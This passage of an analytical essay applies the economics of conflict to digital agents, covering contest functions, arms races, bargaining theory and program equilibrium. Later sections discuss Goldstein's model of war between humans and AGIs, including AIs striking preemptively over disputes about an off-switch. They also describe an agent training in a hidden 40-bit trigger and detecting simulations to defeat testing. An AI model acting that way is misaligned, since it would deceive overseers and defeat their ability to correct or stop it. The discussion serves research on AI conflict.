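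These thefts also don't kill anyone. The jaredfromsubway.eth bot that lost $7.5 million was its operator's second, and the operator can pay for a third, whereas an emulation on a subsistence wage might not survive such a loss.

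## How much goes into protection, arms and races

Ethereum's trading bots can take money from one another only in ways the ledger allows. Where no ledger or court sets such limits, agents have to protect what they hold by force, or by showing they could use force. Economists ask how self-interested agents in this situation would divide their resources between producing things and fighting over what everyone has produced. Trygve Haavelmo modelled that choice in 1954, but economists largely ignored the problem until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took it up decades later.

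### How arms turn into winnings

A contest function is a formula that turns each side's spending on arms into its chance of winning, or into its share of what the two sides are fighting over. Arms here means anything that improves an agent's position in the fight, such as intrusion tools, monitoring programs or armed guards at a data centre. If agents A and B spend g1 and g2, the most common version gives A

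p = g1^m / (g1^m + g2^m)

and gives B the rest. The exponent m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly a lead in arms turns into a lead in winnings. Suppose A has 20 servers working on arms and B has 10. A wins 59 per cent if m is ½, 67 per cent if m is 1 and 80 per cent if m is 2.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, give one possible basis for this formula. If each side's performance in a fight equals its arms multiplied by a random factor of a particular kind, the formula gives the chance that A performs better. The less luck matters, the higher m is. They knew of no attempt to estimate a contest function from data, so any value of m for digital agents is a guess. One undiscovered flaw might open all of a victim's machines at once, which would make a small lead in skill decisive, but the lead would disappear once the victim found and patched the flaw.

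The formula also assumes that only the ratio of arms matters, so 20 servers against 10 give the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares this with a version in which the difference matters, so 20 against 10 gives the same odds as 2,000 against 1,990. The two versions differ most for an agent with no arms, which loses everything to an opponent with a single armed server if the ratio matters but still keeps a share if the difference matters.

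### Two equal agents

Suppose A and B each have resources R. Each spends some amount g on arms and turns the rest into output, one unit for one unit. Each keeps the secure part of its own output. The insecure share of both outputs, written θ, goes into a common pool, which the contest function divides. A therefore ends up with

(1 − θ)(R − g1) + pθ(2R − g1 − g2)

A should keep adding arms until one more unit wins no more than it costs. Because the two agents are alike, they choose the same g and each gets half the pool. From that position, an extra unit of arms raises A's share by m/4g. The pool is worth 2θ(R − g), so the extra unit wins A mθ(R − g)/2g. It costs A one unit of output, of which A would have kept the secure part, 1 − θ, and half of the insecure part, θ/2. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

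g = mθR / (2 − θ + θm)

Suppose agents A and B each have 100 servers that produce one unit each, the insecure share is 0.2 and m is 1. If neither arms, each ends up with 100 units. But A could then move one server to arms, win the whole pool and finish with 119 units, leaving B with 80. B could do the same, so both arm until each has ten servers on arms. An eleventh would raise A's share of the pool from 50 to 52.4 per cent, which is worth slightly less than the output A would give up.

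Each agent now has 90 units instead of 100 and still gets half the pool. Together they have used the work of 20 servers to compete for 36 units. They can lose this much without fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that agents who care only about their average winnings would choose the same arms whether they fought for the whole pool or divided it peacefully in proportion to their arms.

The table gives the share of resources that goes into arms under different assumptions.

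| Insecure share | Two agents, m = ½ | Two agents, m = 1 | Two agents, m = 2 | Ten agents, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.2 | 5.3% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 25% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 (no enforcement) | 33% | 50% | 67% | 90% |

Better enforcement reduces arming in every column. With m equal to 1, two agents put half of everything they have into arms when there is no enforcement, and 2.5 per cent when the insecure share is cut to 0.05.

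The formula stops working when fighting is very decisive. With an insecure share of 0.2 and m above 2.25, it has each agent putting more than 20 servers into arms. Either agent would then do better to abandon the pool and keep the 80 units that nobody can take. But if B abandons the pool, A needs hardly any arms to win it, which gives B a reason to compete again. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so the agents would have to vary their choices unpredictably. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that m is at most 1.

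The conclusion that somebody always arms also depends on whether the agents' shares of the pool are set by the ratio of their armed servers or by the difference. If the difference matters, and a lead of one armed server adds less than 2.25 percentage points to A's share, A gains less from its first armed server than the 0.9 units it gives up to arm it. Neither agent then has a reason to start arming. The ratio version suits property that anyone can take if nobody guards it, like an account with a published password. It is less convincing for a server in a locked building, which is hard to rob even if its owner has spent nothing on arms.

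### More rivals, and unequal ones

Each agent arms more as the number of contestants rises, because an agent that already gets half the pool has less left to win than one that gets a tenth. With n equal agents and m equal to 1, each puts θR(n − 1)/n into arms, where R is the agent's resources and θ is the insecure share. When θ is 0.2, this is 10 per cent of each agent's resources with two agents and 18 per cent with ten. The fraction never exceeds θ, however many agents join.

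Alliances can reverse part of this increase. If the ten agents formed two groups of five, and each group acted as one, the share of their resources going to arms would fall from 18 to 10 per cent. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups tends to reduce conflict overall, but members then compete over how to divide what the group has won. Shulman's superorganisms might avoid much of this internal competition, since their members share the same aims.

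When two agents start with unequal wealth, fighting over resources tends to narrow the gap. Suppose A has 140 servers and B has 60, with the insecure share at 0.2 and m at 1. Both put ten servers into arms, because an extra unit of arms wins the same amount for either of them. That is a sixth of B's resources but only a fourteenth of A's. A ends up with 122 units and B with 58, so A loses 18 units and B loses two. With no enforcement at all, each would put 50 servers into arms and end up with 50 units. Hirshleifer called this tendency for poorer contestants to catch up the paradox of power. Without enforcement, B catches up fully only if it starts with more than a third of A's resources, and some other assumptions about production weaken the tendency.

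A difference in productivity can even leave the better producer with less than its rival. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, explain that the less productive side gives up less output by arming, so it arms more and takes a larger share. Suppose A and B each have 100 servers, there is no enforcement, and A produces four units per server while B produces one. With m equal to 1, A puts about 42 servers into arms and B about 83. Total output falls from 500 units to 250. A gets 83 units instead of the 400 it could have produced in peace, and B gets 167 instead of 100.

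Conflict over resources could discourage agents from becoming more productive. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite work by Gonzalez, who showed that a producer may refuse a better technology, even a free one, if it would weaken its position in a conflict. The argument is weaker for general-purpose AI systems, because an agent that writes better software than its rivals may also write better intrusion tools.

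### Arming over time

In the model so far, agents choose their arms once and then divide the pool, but real rivals meet repeatedly and their arms may last. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two equal states whose arms accumulate from one period to the next. The states may keep building up until a single period of extra arming would not make an attack worthwhile for either.

The point at which digital agents would stop arming depends on how much one could add to its arsenal before the other noticed. A tank factory takes years to build, but a server could switch from drafting contracts to searching for security flaws within a day. If agents can convert production to arms that quickly and secretly, each may want a large margin of safety. Some digital weapons are also short-lived, since a patch can make an intrusion tool useless overnight. Agents that rely on such tools would have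 to keep devoting resources to replacing them.

Spending on arms also slows growth when it takes resources away from investment, and Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that these losses compound. The effect would be large in an economy that grew as fast as the one Shulman describes. Suppose output would double every three weeks if agents reinvested everything, but they spend a tenth of it on arms and reinvest the rest. After a year, the economy would be less than a third of the size it would have reached without the spending on arms.

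Norms can reduce spending on arms. In another of Skaperdas and Vaidya's models, two agents can divide disputed income partly according to their arms and partly equally. If 40 units are in dispute and only arms count, each agent spends 10 units on arms. If arms count for half of the division, each spends 5. If the agents always split the income equally, arms are useless and neither spends anything on them.

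An equal split is hard to sustain if fighting does little damage. An agent that expects its rival to be unarmed could buy a few weapons, refuse the split and win all 40 units, less what the fight destroys. This is profitable when fighting would destroy less than half of the disputed income. If it would destroy only a fifth, the agents can keep the peace only by giving arms a weight of at least a fifth in the division, which leads each to spend two units on arms. Agents that could seize one another's servers intact and restore lost copies from backups might therefore need more arms to keep the peace than agents whose fights would destroy everything they were fighting over.

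### Defences that deter every attack

A model that treats arms as a single quantity does not distinguish attack from defense. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate offensive weapons, which agents use to take property, from fortifications, which only protect it. They focus on the possibility that nobody buys offensive weapons and every claim to property is fully secure, even though no authority protects those claims.

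An agent that sets up its defence first could deter theft entirely. Suppose B holds 20 units that A could take, and a server on attack counts for a quarter as much as a server on defence. B assigns five servers to defence, and A sees them before deciding how many of its own to assign to attack. The first server A assigns would win at most one unit, which A could have produced honestly with it. A therefore does not attack, and B keeps all 20 units but gives up the five units its defending servers could have produced.

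Now suppose attack is as effective as defence. B would need 20 defending servers to deter A completely, which would cost as much as the property they protect. B does best to assign five. A then assigns five to attack and takes half of the 20 units, so B loses 15 units in all, counting its five defending servers. In this example, deterring every attack is B's best choice only if attack is at most half as effective as defence.

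A further improvement in attack makes B worse off but reduces the waste. If a server on attack counts for twice as much as one on defence, B assigns only 2.5 servers, while A assigns 3.75 and takes 15 of the 20 units. Together they now use 6.25 servers on the contest instead of ten. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) makes a related argument about states. Drawing on a formal model and historical cases, it argues that a greater advantage for attackers can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions, contrary to the common view that it always makes matters worse.

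This kind of deterrence works only if the attacker sees the defences and believes in them. That may be difficult with software, because an owner who reveals exactly how it guards a server also helps intruders look for gaps. In the example, A also makes only one large decision. A thief that can try thousands of anonymous break-ins that each use few resources is harder to discourage, because it can test the defences itself instead of relying on anyone's claims.

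Fortifications also have to stay in place. In a paper on territorial disputes, Grossman asks why even states that settle a border peacefully usually fortify it. He assumes that a settlement lasts only if both sides' promises not to attack are credible. Strong defences on one side can make the other side's promise easier to believe, because the other side would gain less by attacking.

### Racing for what nobody owns

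Some resources have no owner, such as an unclaimed orbit, a new source of energy or the matter of an uninhabited star system. Agents can take these without robbing anyone, but they may put a lot of their own resources into claiming them first.

In the simplest contest, n equal agents compete for a prize worth V, and each one's share equals its share of total spending. If each spends g, one more unit of spending raises an agent's share by (n − 1)/(n²g). Agents stop when that extra share is worth exactly one unit, so each spends (n − 1)V/n². Together they spend

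(n − 1)V/n

Two agents therefore spend half of the prize between them, ten spend 90 per cent and 100 spend 99 per cent. If the prize is 1,000 units, each agent makes an average profit of 250 units when there are two agents and 10 units when there are ten. If the fastest agent always wins the whole prize, even two agents spend all of it between them on average.

Spending is proportional to V, so races over more valuable resources are more expensive. Skaperdas and Vaidya find the same in a model of two groups contesting oil-bearing land, where spending on arms rises with the price of oil. Over some range of prices, selling the oil abroad makes the country poorer, because the extra arms cost more than the extra trade brings in. They cite evidence from Colombia, where Dube and Vargas found that a 137 per cent rise in the oil price between 1998 and 2005 increased paramilitary attacks by an additional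 14 per cent in the average oil-producing municipality. The direction fits the model, though the study measured attacks rather than spending on arms.

How much of this spending is wasted depends on where it goes. Ethereum's block assemblers receive the bots' bids and can spend them on something else, but when two agents burn fuel racing to an asteroid, the fuel is lost. An authority could turn most of that waste into revenue by auctioning the asteroid in advance, but only if it could keep the losing bidders away.

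### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models the most extreme version of such a race, interstellar colonisation. Probes, which Hanson calls seeds, land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds towards stars further out. He assumes that the first seed to land at an oasis gets it, because he sees no practical way to enforce a claim to an empty star against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

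Hanson assumes that colonies differ in their habits, that each makes its own decisions and that the process continues long enough to select among them. He does not assume that colonists value speed for its own sake. Suppose one in 500 seeds survives the journey. A frontier colony that waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds founds two new colonies, while a neighbour that launches earlier with only 500 founds one. The neighbour's line does not multiply, but it has moved ahead, and its descendants will reach the next empty stars first.

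As long as any line at the frontier is multiplying, a variant can overtake it by trading some of that growth for speed. The frontier stabilizes only when lines can't go any faster without dying out. At that point, on average, only one of the seeds each colony launches survives to found another colony. Each colony invests everything it produces in growth until growth slows to a certain rate, then spends all its accumulated capital on seeds all at once.

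In this race, it is worth giving up a very large number of seeds to make the rest tougher. Hanson calculates that if the risk of destruction is the same over every stretch of the journey, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth the same as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far.

Shulman describes the outcome as colonisers evolving to spend "almost all available resources" on faster colonisation, leaving little for lives worth living. This fairly describes how frontier colonies use the wealth they build up. But Hanson's colonists leave when growth slows, so they do not exhaust every star they visit. In his model, large regions behind the frontier can hold vast unused resources, and he suggests our own surroundings might look like that even if a wave of colonists had already passed.

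The result depends heavily on many generations of competition. *Space races* points out that Hanson's seeds travel relatively short distances, which gives selection many chances to act. A civilisation that sent probes much farther could settle the universe in a few generations with limited resources, though the authors' earlier model of this did not optimise for speed. They therefore ask whether even a very aggressive species would have to use up most of what it found.

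Colonists with other aims might also survive selection for speed at the frontier by postponing those aims. A civilisation that wants to fill the stars with happy people could spend everything on speed at the frontier and create those people later, in the regions it has already settled. This plan works only if the original aims last through a very long period of racing and someone can protect the settled stars from later arrivals. Hanson's model leaves out differences in the resources needed to defend oases, so it cannot be used to judge whether that protection is possible.

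A race also occurs only if the contestants cannot agree to slow down. Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants behave at such a frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Shulman thinks emulations might try to form a singleton for this reason, and that they would have to do so before dispersing because distance would make it impossible afterwards.

### What people spend

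Human military spending provides a rough check on these models. According to SIPRI (2026), the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025. That was 2.5 per cent of global output and the highest total SIPRI has recorded. In the two-agent model with m equal to 1, agents spend 2.5 per cent on arms when the insecure share is 5 per cent. With many agents, the corresponding share is closer to 2.5 per cent.

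Countries at war spend far more. Russia's military spending reached 7.5 per cent of its output in 2025, and SIPRI puts Ukraine's at 40 per cent, the highest in the world. Ukraine's figure corresponds to an insecure share of 80 per cent in the two-agent model. Such conversions are only suggestive, because states arm for many reasons besides protecting or seizing output. But the gap between 2.5 and 40 per cent shows that people with broadly similar technology can spend very different amounts relative to output, depending on the threats they face.

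Official military budgets also understate the cost of protection because they leave out some spending on intelligence, long-term care for veterans and civilian research with military purposes, as Skaperdas and Vaidya note. Even so, official military spending as a share of output is at least as large as the harm economists usually attribute to taxes, which they put at 0.5 to 2.48 per cent of output. It is far larger than the 0.01 to 0.2 per cent they give for trade restrictions.

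Protection against fellow citizens costs even more. California budgeted $14.75 billion for prisons and rehabilitation in 2023–24, about 65 per cent of what it spent on higher education. Anderson's lower estimate of the net cost of crime in the United States, which includes the harm done as well as prevention, is about three times the country's 2025 military spending of $954 billion.

Security spending is easy to overlook because it counts towards measured output. Skaperdas and Vaidya observe that a society in which everyone arms against everyone else could have higher measured output than one in which people keep their promises, yet be much less safe and possibly worse off. The same could happen among digital agents. If agents A and B each rent ten extra servers to guard against the other, the data centre's sales go up, but neither agent has any more servers for other work.

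## Why agents would fight instead of settling

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so even heavily armed agents that can foresee how a war would probably end could agree on a similar division in advance and share what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that most accounts of war never explain why states fail to do this. He said an explanation has to show why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred, not just that a leader expected to gain from war or that no authority could prevent it. This puzzle is the starting point of the bargaining model of war.

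### The deals that both sides prefer

Suppose agents A and B dispute a data centre worth 100 units. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 units from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. A will therefore accept any deal that gives it more than 50, and B will accept any deal that gives A less than 70, since that leaves B more than 30. The splits between those figures, which both sides prefer to war, are called the bargaining range.

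If the prize is worth V, A's chance of winning is p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, the range runs from

pV − c_A to pV + c_B

The width of the range is the total cost of war, which is 20 units here. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, the range would move to 80–100 but stay just as wide. B would get little, but still more than it could expect from fighting.

The less agents would lose in a war, the narrower the range of settlements both sides would accept. If agents with good backups would lose only one unit each, the range would shrink to 59–61. A deal would still exist, but a small error in either side's estimate could keep them from finding it.

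### Strength that nobody can prove

Now suppose the two agents disagree about the odds. A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, so it won't accept less than 80 − 10 = 70. B puts A's chance at 0.5, so it expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war and won't let A have more than 60. No split satisfies both. This happens whenever the difference between their estimates, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds their combined losses from fighting. Here the difference is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 units, and the combined losses are only 20.

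Rational agents with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so Fearon traces such disagreements to private information, which only one side has. For example, A may have found a flaw in the software that guards B's servers. If B knew this, it would lower its estimate of its chances and the two could settle. But A gets a better deal when B thinks A is strong, so A would claim to have found a flaw even if it hadn't, and B has no reason to believe the claim. A could prove the claim by revealing the flaw, but B would then patch it.

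Japan's government was in a similar position before its war with Russia in 1904. It had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its largely untested army had improved. Russia's leaders thought Japan too weak to attack and refused to compromise. They would not have believed Japanese claims of strength, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to succeed.

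An agent that doesn't know its rival's strength may choose to risk war. Suppose A and B are dividing a resource worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A would win with probability 0.8 if it has found a flaw and 0.4 if it has not. B thinks the two cases equally likely and can make one offer. A would accept 70 in either case, which would leave B with 30. If B offers 30 instead, A will accept if it has found nothing, leaving B with 70, but will fight if it has found a flaw, leaving B with an expected 10. The low offer is therefore worth 40 to B on average, so B does better to make it, despite a 50 per cent chance of war.

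Whether war breaks out in this example depends on the one fact B does not know. *War Is in the Error Term* extends this point to criticize Fearon. It argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

Private information can also lead an agent to fight over something that isn't worth a war. An agent with many rivals may turn down a reasonable deal with one of them so that the others don't conclude that it gives in easily to threats. This motive could be stronger among copies, because a concession by one copy suggests how all the others would behave.

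Fighting reveals strength, however, so private information explains the start of a war better than its continuation. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) cites figures showing that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After five years of fighting, both sides usually understand each other's abilities well. Powell also doubts that ignorance explains why Britain fought Germany in 1939. Britain had been unsure what Hitler wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it grew more certain.

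### Promises that a growing agent will break

Even agents that agree about the odds of winning a fight may be unable to trust each other. In a commitment problem, both sides would prefer a deal to fighting, but the deal fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

Suppose the data centre produces 100 units this year and 100 next year. B is stronger and would win a war this year with probability 0.8, but A is growing faster, so B's chance will fall to 0.2 next year. Whoever wins a war this year keeps the output of both years, and each side loses 10 units by fighting in either year. War now is therefore worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to B. If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most 100 this year. Next year A will offer only what B could expect from fighting, which is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. B attacks this year because peace is worth at most 110 to it, compared with 150 for war.

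Both A and B would prefer a binding deal to war. A expects only 30 units from war this year, so it would do better to promise B 80 units in each of the two years and keep 20 each year, for a total of 40. B would end up with 160. But B knows that next year A will be strong enough to refuse to hand over the 80 units, so A's promise is of no use to B even if A means it when making it.

Peace holds if B's position weakens less. If B's chance of winning falls only to 0.7, A has to offer B 60 next year, and peace can be worth up to 160 to B. The result also depends on who makes next year's offer. If B does, it can demand everything except what A could expect from fighting.

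| B's chance of winning next year | Most that peace is worth to B if A makes next year's offer | Most that peace is worth to B if B makes it | War now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 160 | 180 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 170 | 150 |
| 0.4 | 130 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 130 | 150 |

Powell derives a general condition under which no peaceful deal is credible. Write M for what an agent can expect from fighting and T for everything there is to divide over both years. Leaving out any discount for waiting, war follows when

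M_A(next year) − M_A(now) > T − M_A(now) − M_B(now)

The left side is A's gain in power, and the right side is what A and B would together save by not fighting. When B's chance of winning falls to 0.2, A could secure 30 units by fighting now and 70 by fighting next year. A's gain of 40 units is larger than the 20 units that peace would save.

The risk of a fight depends on how fast an agent grows relative to its rival. If two agents both double in size every few weeks, each one's odds of winning may hardly change. The risk rises when one grows much faster than the other or makes a sudden discovery.

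A concession can itself change each side's odds of winning a war. In a later paper that Powell discusses, Fearon found that two sides can transfer territory bit by bit without fighting, as long as each concession changes the odds only slightly. But some assets can't be handed over bit by bit, such as a mountain pass or the key that authorises software updates for every server in a data centre. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fifth of what is in dispute, war is certain only if a concession raises one side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

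Keeping the peace may also use more resources than fighting. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. An agent that has to devote a tenth of its servers to arms every week might likewise prefer one war with heavy losses, if victory would let it put those servers back to work permanently.

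Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of this kind do not explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem. In the example, war solves it only because the winner keeps the data centre permanently. Among digital agents, the loser may have hidden copies that can grow and attack again, which would leave the winner with the same problem.

### First strikes and prizes that cannot be divided

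Fearon illustrates another commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do so. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who has been shot may never be able to retaliate.

Agents can also fail to settle when their odds of winning depend on who attacks first. Suppose A wins the 100-unit data centre with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but only 0.45 if B does, and war costs each agent 10 units. A then needs at least 65 units to hold back and B needs at least 45, but there are only 100 to divide. If A's probabilities were 0.65 and 0.55, A would need 55 units and B 35, and any split that gave A between 55 and 65 would prevent war. War becomes unavoidable once the gap between the two probabilities, multiplied by the value of the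 prize, exceeds the total cost of war. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because an agent that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike first.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. Europe's leaders believed these advantages were very large in July 1914, yet their countries had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mostly narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes private information more likely to cause war. The advantage may be larger among digital agents, since an intruder can lock the owner out within seconds. Hidden backups reduce it, because a surviving copy can strike back.

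Some prizes, such as the only copy of a secret key, lose their value if two agents share them. A and B could still draw lots, with A winning 60 per cent of the time. The draw would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while war would be worth 50 and 30. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing and can still expect 30 from fighting. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because the two sides have no way to make the loser accept the result. Fearon notes that rivals can usually pay each other or take turns, and that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Digital agents can take turns more easily than most rivals, because they can switch a server between users many times a second.

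### Agents that do not mind fighting

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) considers this question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. One part of that work, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, lists the ways in which agents that maximise expected utility could reach an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative. Clifton believes the list is complete apart from a few implausible cases.

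Agents may fight because they have private information they can't or won't disclose, because they can't make binding promises, or because the prize can't be divided and they have no lottery to allocate it. Clifton adds miscoordination, in which peaceful outcomes are available but the agents fail to settle on the same one. In the first example, A might insist on 65 because it expects B to give way, while B insists that A accept 55 because it expects the same of A. They would then fight even though both demands lie inside the bargaining range. Agents might also get stuck in a bad pattern that neither can improve by changing its behaviour alone, or refuse to cooperate because they think others punish cooperation.

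All of this assumes that agents dislike the costs of war. A spiteful agent values its rival's losses, which offset some of its own. If A and B each value a unit lost by the other half as much as a unit they gain themselves, the bargaining range in the first example shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. If they valued the two equally, the range would vanish. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept less than the settlement it wants. Two such agents that want different settlements will fight, even though neither chose to be stubborn as a strategy.

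Clifton considers pure spite unlikely, but even milder spite makes every other cause of war more dangerous. Developers could produce spite by accident if they train agents against one another and keep those with the highest relative scores. An agent that gives up 5 points to make its rival lose 10 would then look like an improvement.

### Humans and AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humanity and AGIs whose goals differ from ours. He limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a much weaker AI would pose little threat and a vastly stronger one would not need to bargain.

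Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. Nobody can convert AI systems' test scores into a chance of victory, and there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from. Such a war might be fought mainly over information and networks, and biological weapons might do nothing to software. Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone doesn't close the bargaining range, since both sides could be equally unsure. But humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, and people who see AIs as mere tools may feel certain of victory. In the first example, humans who felt certain of winning would refuse any deal that gave them less than 90 units.

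Goldstein also expects power to shift quickly towards AIs. Developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. Humanity would then be in B's position in the two-year example, with a reason to attack early. AIs that foresaw this would have a reason to attack even earlier.

He thinks that disputes over whether AIs may improve themselves, or whether humans may keep an off-switch, would be especially hard to settle because any compromise would itself shift power. That seems too pessimistic about self-improvement, which is easier to concede gradually than an off-switch. Fearon's result on gradual concessions suggests that a series of small, visible improvements might not lead to war, whereas one large or secret improvement could.

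Once a war began, Goldstein doubts that the two sides could limit it. Each would prefer a limited war if the other also held back, but would rather fight without restraint than be the only one holding back. With the payoffs he uses, each side holds back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. Human enemies have coordinated on obvious boundaries that mean much the same to both, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. AIs may have no civilians or cities that we could spare in return for their sparing ours, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. These difficulties would be smaller in a war between two AIs of similar design, which could agree to leave each other's backups alone.

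Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs a territory with a border both sides would recognise. He also favours trade between humans and AIs, which would give both more to lose from war.

### Programs that read each other

Software might avoid many of these problems because a program can show another program exactly how it will behave. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before choosing what to do.

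Suppose A and B can each attack or refrain. Both get 100 units if both refrain, and 80 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 120 and its victim 60. Ordinarily each would attack, since attacking pays more whatever the other does. But suppose each submits a program with this rule:

If the other program is identical to this one, refrain. Otherwise, attack.

The two programs match, so neither attacks and each agent gets 100. If A submits any other program, B's program attacks and A gets at most 80. Neither agent can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable without an outside enforcer.

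If agents refrain from attacking only when their programs are identical, a single extra space in one program would start a war. A more flexible program could simulate its rival and copy what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other without end, but Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 that a little randomness solves this. Suppose each program refrains without running a simulation 1 per cent of the time and otherwise copies its simulated rival. The chain of simulations then ends after about 100 steps on average, at a program that refrains, so every program above it refrains too. An agent that always attacks can exploit this program only 1 per cent of the time.

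Clifton cites a more general result from 2010. If agents can make promises that depend on each other's promises, and can draw lots together, they can sustain any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone. This includes the growing agent in the two-year example, which could bind itself to hand over 80 units next year. But the result shows only that peaceful outcomes are possible. Two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by becoming peaceful alone.

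Digital agents could also reveal their strength without revealing their secrets. In Clifton's account, agents could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another and receive back only what they need to reach a deal. A's copy could show B's copy the flaw in B's servers. The copies would report that A's chance of winning is 0.6 and then delete themselves, so B would never learn what the flaw was. A and B could then divide the data centre 60 to 40. Alternatively, B could commit not to use what it learns and then see everything. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed in 2022 that agents able to make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an efficient outcome available.

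Agents will sometimes disclose their strength even without an arrangement for conditional disclosure. If A could prove its strength without losing anything by it, it would do so whenever it was strong. B would then take silence as a sign of weakness, so an agent of middling strength would also want to prove that it wasn't the weakest. Eventually only the weakest agents would have nothing to gain from disclosure. This reasoning fails if the proof would also reveal a secret, and in that case agents need conditional disclosure.

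### Code that nobody can read

These schemes require each agent to understand the other's program or at least run it. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of model weights rather than on written rules. Tennenholtz's rule could still work for two copies of one network, since they can compare files without understanding them. But the copies would also have to compare their memories and instructions, because differences in these can make identical networks behave differently. Two different networks would have to predict each other's behaviour, and no current method can prove how a large network will act in every situation.

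Testing can miss a deliberate change. B could train itself to behave peacefully except when it receives a particular sequence of 40 random bits. There are more than a trillion such sequences, so a million random tests would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. B might also learn to tell a simulation from reality, as with Hanson's staged tests.

Even if A can read B's program perfectly, it learns little unless it knows that B will run that program. B could show A a peaceful program and run an aggressive one, or commit one copy of itself to peace and attack with another. A would need to inspect B's hardware or trust its maker, and would also need some assurance that it had found every copy of B. The agents could instead build a successor together to carry out their treaty, but they would face the same questions about who controlled it.

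Clifton expects these obstacles to matter most while AGI is still new. Agents may be able to start destructive wars before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves. A rival may also grow stronger while an agent is making itself transparent. At the other extreme, very large AI civilisations may be so complex that others can learn how willing they are to fight only by running simulations that use a lot of resources. He also warns that partial progress could make matters worse, since an agent that becomes somewhat better at making credible threats may make more of them.

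### Racing to commit

Perfect credibility would create a different problem, because each side in the first example wants to commit to a demand near the end of the 50–70 range it prefers. Suppose A can commit to accepting nothing below 68, and B can commit to giving A no more than 52. If both stay flexible, they agree on 60. Each cell of the table gives A's outcome, then B's.

| | B stays flexible | B commits |
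|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 60, 40 | 52, 48 |
| A commits | 68, 32 | 50, 30 (war) |

If B has already committed, A does best to give way. A therefore wants to commit first, and may even avoid finding out what B has done, because looking first can only take away its chance to commit. B reasons the same way. If they choose at the same moment, each does better by committing as long as it thinks the other is less than 80 per cent likely to do so. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits with a probability of 80 per cent, so they go to war 64 per cent of the time. A then gets 53.6 units on average and B gets 33.6, less than each would get if both stayed flexible.

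Researchers call this problem a commitment race, and greater intelligence does not obviously remove it. Clifton notes that however credible their promises are, agents will sometimes have to commit while unsure what others have committed to. He suggests a fallback in which agents whose commitments clash try another round of bargaining before they fight. Suppose the fallback gives A 55 units and B 35 and wastes only 10. Each agent now does better by committing, whatever the other does, so their demands always clash. But each still gets slightly more than it did on average without the fallback.

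### The revenge term

An agent can make an especially strong commitment to retaliate by changing its own goals to value retaliation. Omohundro calls the added goal a revenge term. Suppose A could gain 20 units by attacking B, and B could retaliate by giving up 15 units to make A lose 40. Without a revenge term, B has no reason to retaliate once the attack is over, so A can attack safely. If B adds a term that makes revenge worth 25 units to it, B will retaliate, and A would lose 20 units overall by attacking. Once B proves it has the term, A leaves it alone, and B loses almost nothing by making the threat.

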